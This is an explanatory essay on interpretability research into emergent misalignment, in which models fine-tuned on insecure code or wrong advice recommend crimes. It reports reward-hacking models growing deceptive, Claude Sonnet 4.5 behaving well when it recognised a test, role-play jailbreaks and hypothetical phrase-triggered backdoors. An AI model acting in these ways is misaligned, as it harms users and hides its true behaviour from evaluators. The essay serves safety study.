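To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers must first propose that algorithm. This is easy for tasks such as adding numbers or checking a price. But people also want to explain behaviour for which nobody has an algorithm in mind, such as why a chatbot trained to write faulty code starts to recommend crimes. Researchers have explained this behaviour in terms of a character that the model plays, a direction in its activations, and a small change to its weights.

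### Misalignment after training on insecure code

Developers first train a language model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents (pre-training), then train it further on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning). In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

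*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So flawed code alone is not enough to produce it. It seems to matter that the answers harm someone who has not asked for flawed code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect well beyond programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested each model on 44 of Betley's prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions. Every set of wrong advice produced misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about car maintenance gave suggestions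 that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. The reward was a single number, like the one Mazzoni and colleagues used to train their parietal network. It carried far less information than 6,000 written examples, but it still caused misalignment. Wang and colleagues inferred that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

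### Explaining the change by personas

They looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations using only a few active parts at a time. Each part, called a latent, has its own direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the activations (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but 5 times the third direction gives the same result with one latent instead of two. If the third latent is usually active in sarcastic text, researchers may label it "sarcasm". The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents and took activations from the model's middle layer as input.

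Wang and colleagues compared the latents before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity on the 44 prompts had increased most. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model ran. Ten latents had the strongest effect on misalignment. Adding any of them to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

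The most powerful of the ten latents responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because that makes the training answers more probable. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's behaviour changes on unrelated questions too. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

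The steering succeeded partly because the researchers had chosen the ten latents for their effect on misalignment. A model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests provides better evidence, because they had not selected the toxic persona latent for this case. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but the latent was more active in it than in a model that did not cheat, and the cheating model was more deceptive in other tests.

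Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. Steering with single latents raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rate. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the claim that the characters come from pre-training. Fine-tuning also weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so it did more than strengthen bad characters.

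*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found that, after training on wrong advice, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion may contribute in some models, but it cannot be the whole explanation if a model without that safety training shows the same effect.

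The persona account also leaves differences between the models unexplained. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent makes it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire does make it state more falsehoods. Models trained on subtly wrong advice have a more active latent for understatement, and those trained on obviously wrong advice have more active latents for sarcasm. No single latent produces the same pattern of behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. "The model adopts a bad persona" therefore summarises several changes, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a deeper account may require circuits.

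### What the weights could add

A persona account describes what became more active after fine-tuning, but not which weights changed or on which inputs the change takes effect. Edward Turner and colleagues made these questions easier to answer by producing misalignment with a much smaller change to the model. According to Wang and colleagues, the change could be as small as a "rank-1" change to a single weight matrix, the table of weights used to compute one set of activations from another.

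If a matrix turns 5,000 activations into another 5,000, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 25 million weights independently. A rank-1 change uses only two lists of 5,000 numbers. One list measures how far the incoming activity points in a certain direction, and the other is the pattern that the change adds to the output in proportion to that measurement. In a miniature version with three incoming activations, let the measuring list be (0.5, 0, −0.5). For the activity (2, 1, 0) the measurement is

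(0.5 × 2) + (0 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0) = 1

so the change adds the whole pattern. For (1, 3, 1) the measurement is zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

Steering with a latent adds the same pattern whatever the input, so it cannot reveal whether the fine-tuned model becomes misaligned on all questions or only on those with some particular feature. A weight-level account could show this, and also whether different parts of the weight change do different things. Anna Soligo and colleagues found a single direction that controls misalignment in many models, but also found that separate rank-1 changes within one misaligned model may specialise in different kinds of bad behaviour.

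Reading the numbers alone would not show that the added pattern is a toxic persona. Researchers also have to find out what the pattern does in the rest of the model, which means describing activations at a higher level. Neither the final weights nor the persona alone can explain why fine-tuning produces a general change in behaviour, since a model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves normally would fit the training examples equally well. To explain this, researchers would have to track the weights during fine-tuning, as Nanda and colleagues did for the network that learned to add.

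### Building an explanation from circuits

Some researchers hope to explain language models by finding their parts and working out how the parts combine, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook defended it in 2024, arguing that the usual methods for explaining AI systems divide the problem into pieces and never show how a trained system works as a whole. They recommend following biologists, who have long faced the same difficulty with organisms and combine many strategies to discover how a system is organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations of a model to be causal, falsifiable and about structures that really exist in it, which is close to what Craver demands of explanations in neuroscience.

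In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to meet demands of this kind with a method called circuit tracing. They replaced parts of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute built from features similar to an autoencoder's latents. For a given prompt, they could then diagram which features influenced which others in producing the answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This description was wrong, but nobody could have discovered that from the model's correct answer.

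Lindsey and colleagues reported that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram covers one prompt, does not explain how the attention layers select the positions they combine, and includes error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. These limits are serious for anyone who wants a complete account of the model, but they matter less for the claim about addition, which the researchers could test by changing the features on each path.

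### Starting from patterns of activity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think this programme starts in the wrong place. They compare language models to the weather, which forecasters predict without following every molecule. They prefer representation engineering, which starts with patterns of activity across many units. Researchers might record a model's activity during honest and dishonest answers, then subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. If two units average (2, 1) for honest answers and (1, 3) for dishonest ones, the difference is (1, −2). Adding a positive multiple of this difference to the model's activity should make it more honest, and measuring how far new activity points in that direction may help to detect dishonesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the approach has made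 models more honest and more resistant to attack, and has removed dangerous knowledge from them.

One of their arguments is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a paragraph that a person can grasp is unlikely to capture what the model does. If it could, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it has little force against a short explanation of one behaviour. The persona account of emergent misalignment, for example, fits into a paragraph and is not meant to replace the model.

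They also argue that compression loses the rare cases in which rules fail, and that these are often the dangerous ones. That is true, but it is at least as strong an objection to representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty leaves out more than a circuit diagram does. The comparison with the weather has a similar weakness. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they still explain the weather by its larger parts, dividing the atmosphere into cells and calculating how each affects its neighbours.

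Their strongest argument is the field's record of failures. Some popular methods for highlighting the important regions of an image gave nearly the same result after researchers had randomised layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded most to other kinds when tested on a different set of texts. A study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find components involved in one task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. These failures show that a plausible label for a component is weak evidence of what it does, as it was for the transistors that seemed to specialise in Donkey Kong. They do not show that studying parts is the mistake, because a direction labelled "honesty" could fail on new text in the same way.

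The work on emergent misalignment draws on both programmes. Wang and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that mechanistic researchers had developed to identify a model's basic parts. They then used the directions as a representation engineer would. Soligo and colleagues obtained a similar direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average activity during aligned answers from the average activity during misaligned ones.

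### What sparse autoencoders are good for

Researchers had hoped that the latents of a sparse autoencoder would be the concepts a model really uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of this hope in 2025. The task was to detect harmful user requests to the model Gemma 2, even when they contained a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get round safety training. If latents correspond to real concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should not depend on accidental features of the training examples, and so should work better on new kinds of jailbreak.

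The competitor was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer and compares it with a threshold. The probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. A detector with a single latent could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 latents it fitted them and worked on similar new examples, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one applied to the activations themselves, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

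The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because the researchers had first used the latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless requests, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. There is also direct evidence that latents can miss what they are supposed to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

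These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' success because the tasks were different. The researchers studying harmful requests knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples, from which a probe could learn the right direction. Wang and colleagues were investigating a surprising change that they had no good description of. The autoencoder gave them candidates to test by steering, and it did not have to contain every concept in the model for this to work. They also acknowledged that their case was easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will, and were comparing two models that differed only by a short period of training.

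Smith and colleagues made research on autoencoders a lower priority after their results. In December 2025 the team explained a broader change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its main aim was no longer to reverse-engineer networks completely, and it now proposed to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a concrete task. One reason was the error in autoencoders' reconstructions, which showed no sign of disappearing. Another was self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one, so the experiment underestimates what the disabled part normally does.

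The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved well. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations connected with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Their very partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original result was misleading, but not that 8% was the true rate, because the subtraction had only partly removed the recognition.

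### A global workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a high-level account based on a theory from cognitive science about conscious access in people. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately and without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where all of these processes can use it, and this is the information we can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays the same role in language models. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

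They began with what a model could put into words. For each layer, their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in activity affects the scores of possible words, both immediately and later in the text. Suppose that moving the activity by 0.1 in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in one context and not at all in another. The average rate over the two is 2. The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to produce a word from the effects of one context. In symbols, the average is

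J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h is the activity in the chosen layer and h_final is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. Multiplying J by a particular activity, and then applying the model's usual conversion from final activity to words, gives a ranked list of the words that this activity favours. The part of the activity that a small number of these word directions can reproduce (usually up to 25) is its "J-space" part. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity.

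The lens often found words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

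This is a form of interchange intervention. It needs a control because other directions might carry the same concept equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part gave the predicted answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder, which was most of the direction, did so 28% of the time. The latter rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its normal value so that the remainder could not act through it.

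The theory also predicts that routine processing should not need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It was still using information about the language, but not through the representation that controlled its answers to questions. The word "Spanish" appeared in the activity during both tasks, so looking only for that word would not have revealed the difference.

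The exchange works less consistently than these examples suggest. In a test with sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in a form that the lens does not detect. The lens has one direction for each item in the model's vocabulary, so it has none for the many concepts that do not correspond to a single item.

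Anthropic invited outside commentary, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had developed much of the theory about the brain, welcomed the study as a landmark but pointed to several differences between the model and the brain. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) notes that information enters the human workspace suddenly and competes for very limited room, and that loops between brain areas keep it active. A language model has no such loops within a single step, and its capacity of 25 words seemed large compared with the three or four items that people can hold in mind. Later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues reduced this last difference by showing that the words formed only about six coherent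 ideas in total, and that the later layers settled quickly on one interpretation of ambiguous input.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing alongside Dehaene and colleagues, distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" combines. A model might contain some representations that it can report and reason with. These representations might also form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what happens next. And the stream might connect specialised modules, as the theory says it does in the brain. They find strong evidence only for the first, weakest claim. The unusually wide effects of the word directions are not much evidence for a stream, because the lens selects directions for their influence on what the model will write.

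The weakest claim is enough to explain the spider experiment, and calling the representation part of a workspace does not help explain why the answer changed to 6. The borrowed theory is useful where it predicts something further, as it did for the Spanish passage. It would be better supported if researchers could show how information gets into the J-space and that unrelated ideas compete to enter. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain the mechanism by which information enters, so the high-level claim now depends on lower-level work.

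### Choosing a level for a purpose

Several researchers want to combine levels instead of choosing between them. In 2024 Zhonghao He, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues proposed "multilevel interpretability", which sorts the methods of neuroscience and AI research by Marr's three levels and uses them together. The harder task is to make the levels constrain one another, so that a finding at one level can show that a claim at another is wrong. For example, the persona account of emergent misalignment predicts that a fine-tuned model's weights strengthen directions that existed before fine-tuning. A study of the weights could show that they create a new direction instead, which would contradict the account. Researchers can also check the account with the Jacobian lens, which detected the words "secretly" and "trick" in a different model, one disposed to write malicious code.

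The persona level has already proved useful for predicting misbehaviour. When only 5% of the training examples were wrong, none of the models' answers to the 44 prompts was misaligned, but the toxic persona latent had become clearly more active. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of wrong examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Measuring the latent therefore provided a warning that testing the models' answers did not. Developers could not tell from the latent which bad behaviour to expect, but they might be able to with a circuit-level account.

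Repairing the model required much less understanding. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, all from one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. Neither repair used the persona latents. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Testing only the behaviour that prompted a repair therefore cannot show whether the repair removed the cause or only suppressed its most general effects.

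Ruling out a hidden cause is the hardest task. Suppose fine-tuning had made a model malicious only when a certain phrase appeared. The 44 prompts would not contain the phrase, so the toxic persona latent might stay inactive on all of them, and the model would then pass both tests. With a rank-1 change to the weights, researchers could study the direction that the change measures and look for inputs that activate it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more numbers, and comparing the weights before and after would show where they had changed but not what most of the changes do.

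Finding nothing suspicious with a high-level method does not fill this gap, because such methods leave out part of the network's activity. An autoencoder discards some of it, and over 90% of the variation lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed that activity outside the J-space had little independent effect on the concepts they tested, but a hidden cause could involve a concept that nobody has thought to test. To rule out a hidden cause, researchers would need evidence about everything their account omits. Nanda and colleagues had such evidence for modular addition, because the network improved when they deleted everything outside their five frequencies.
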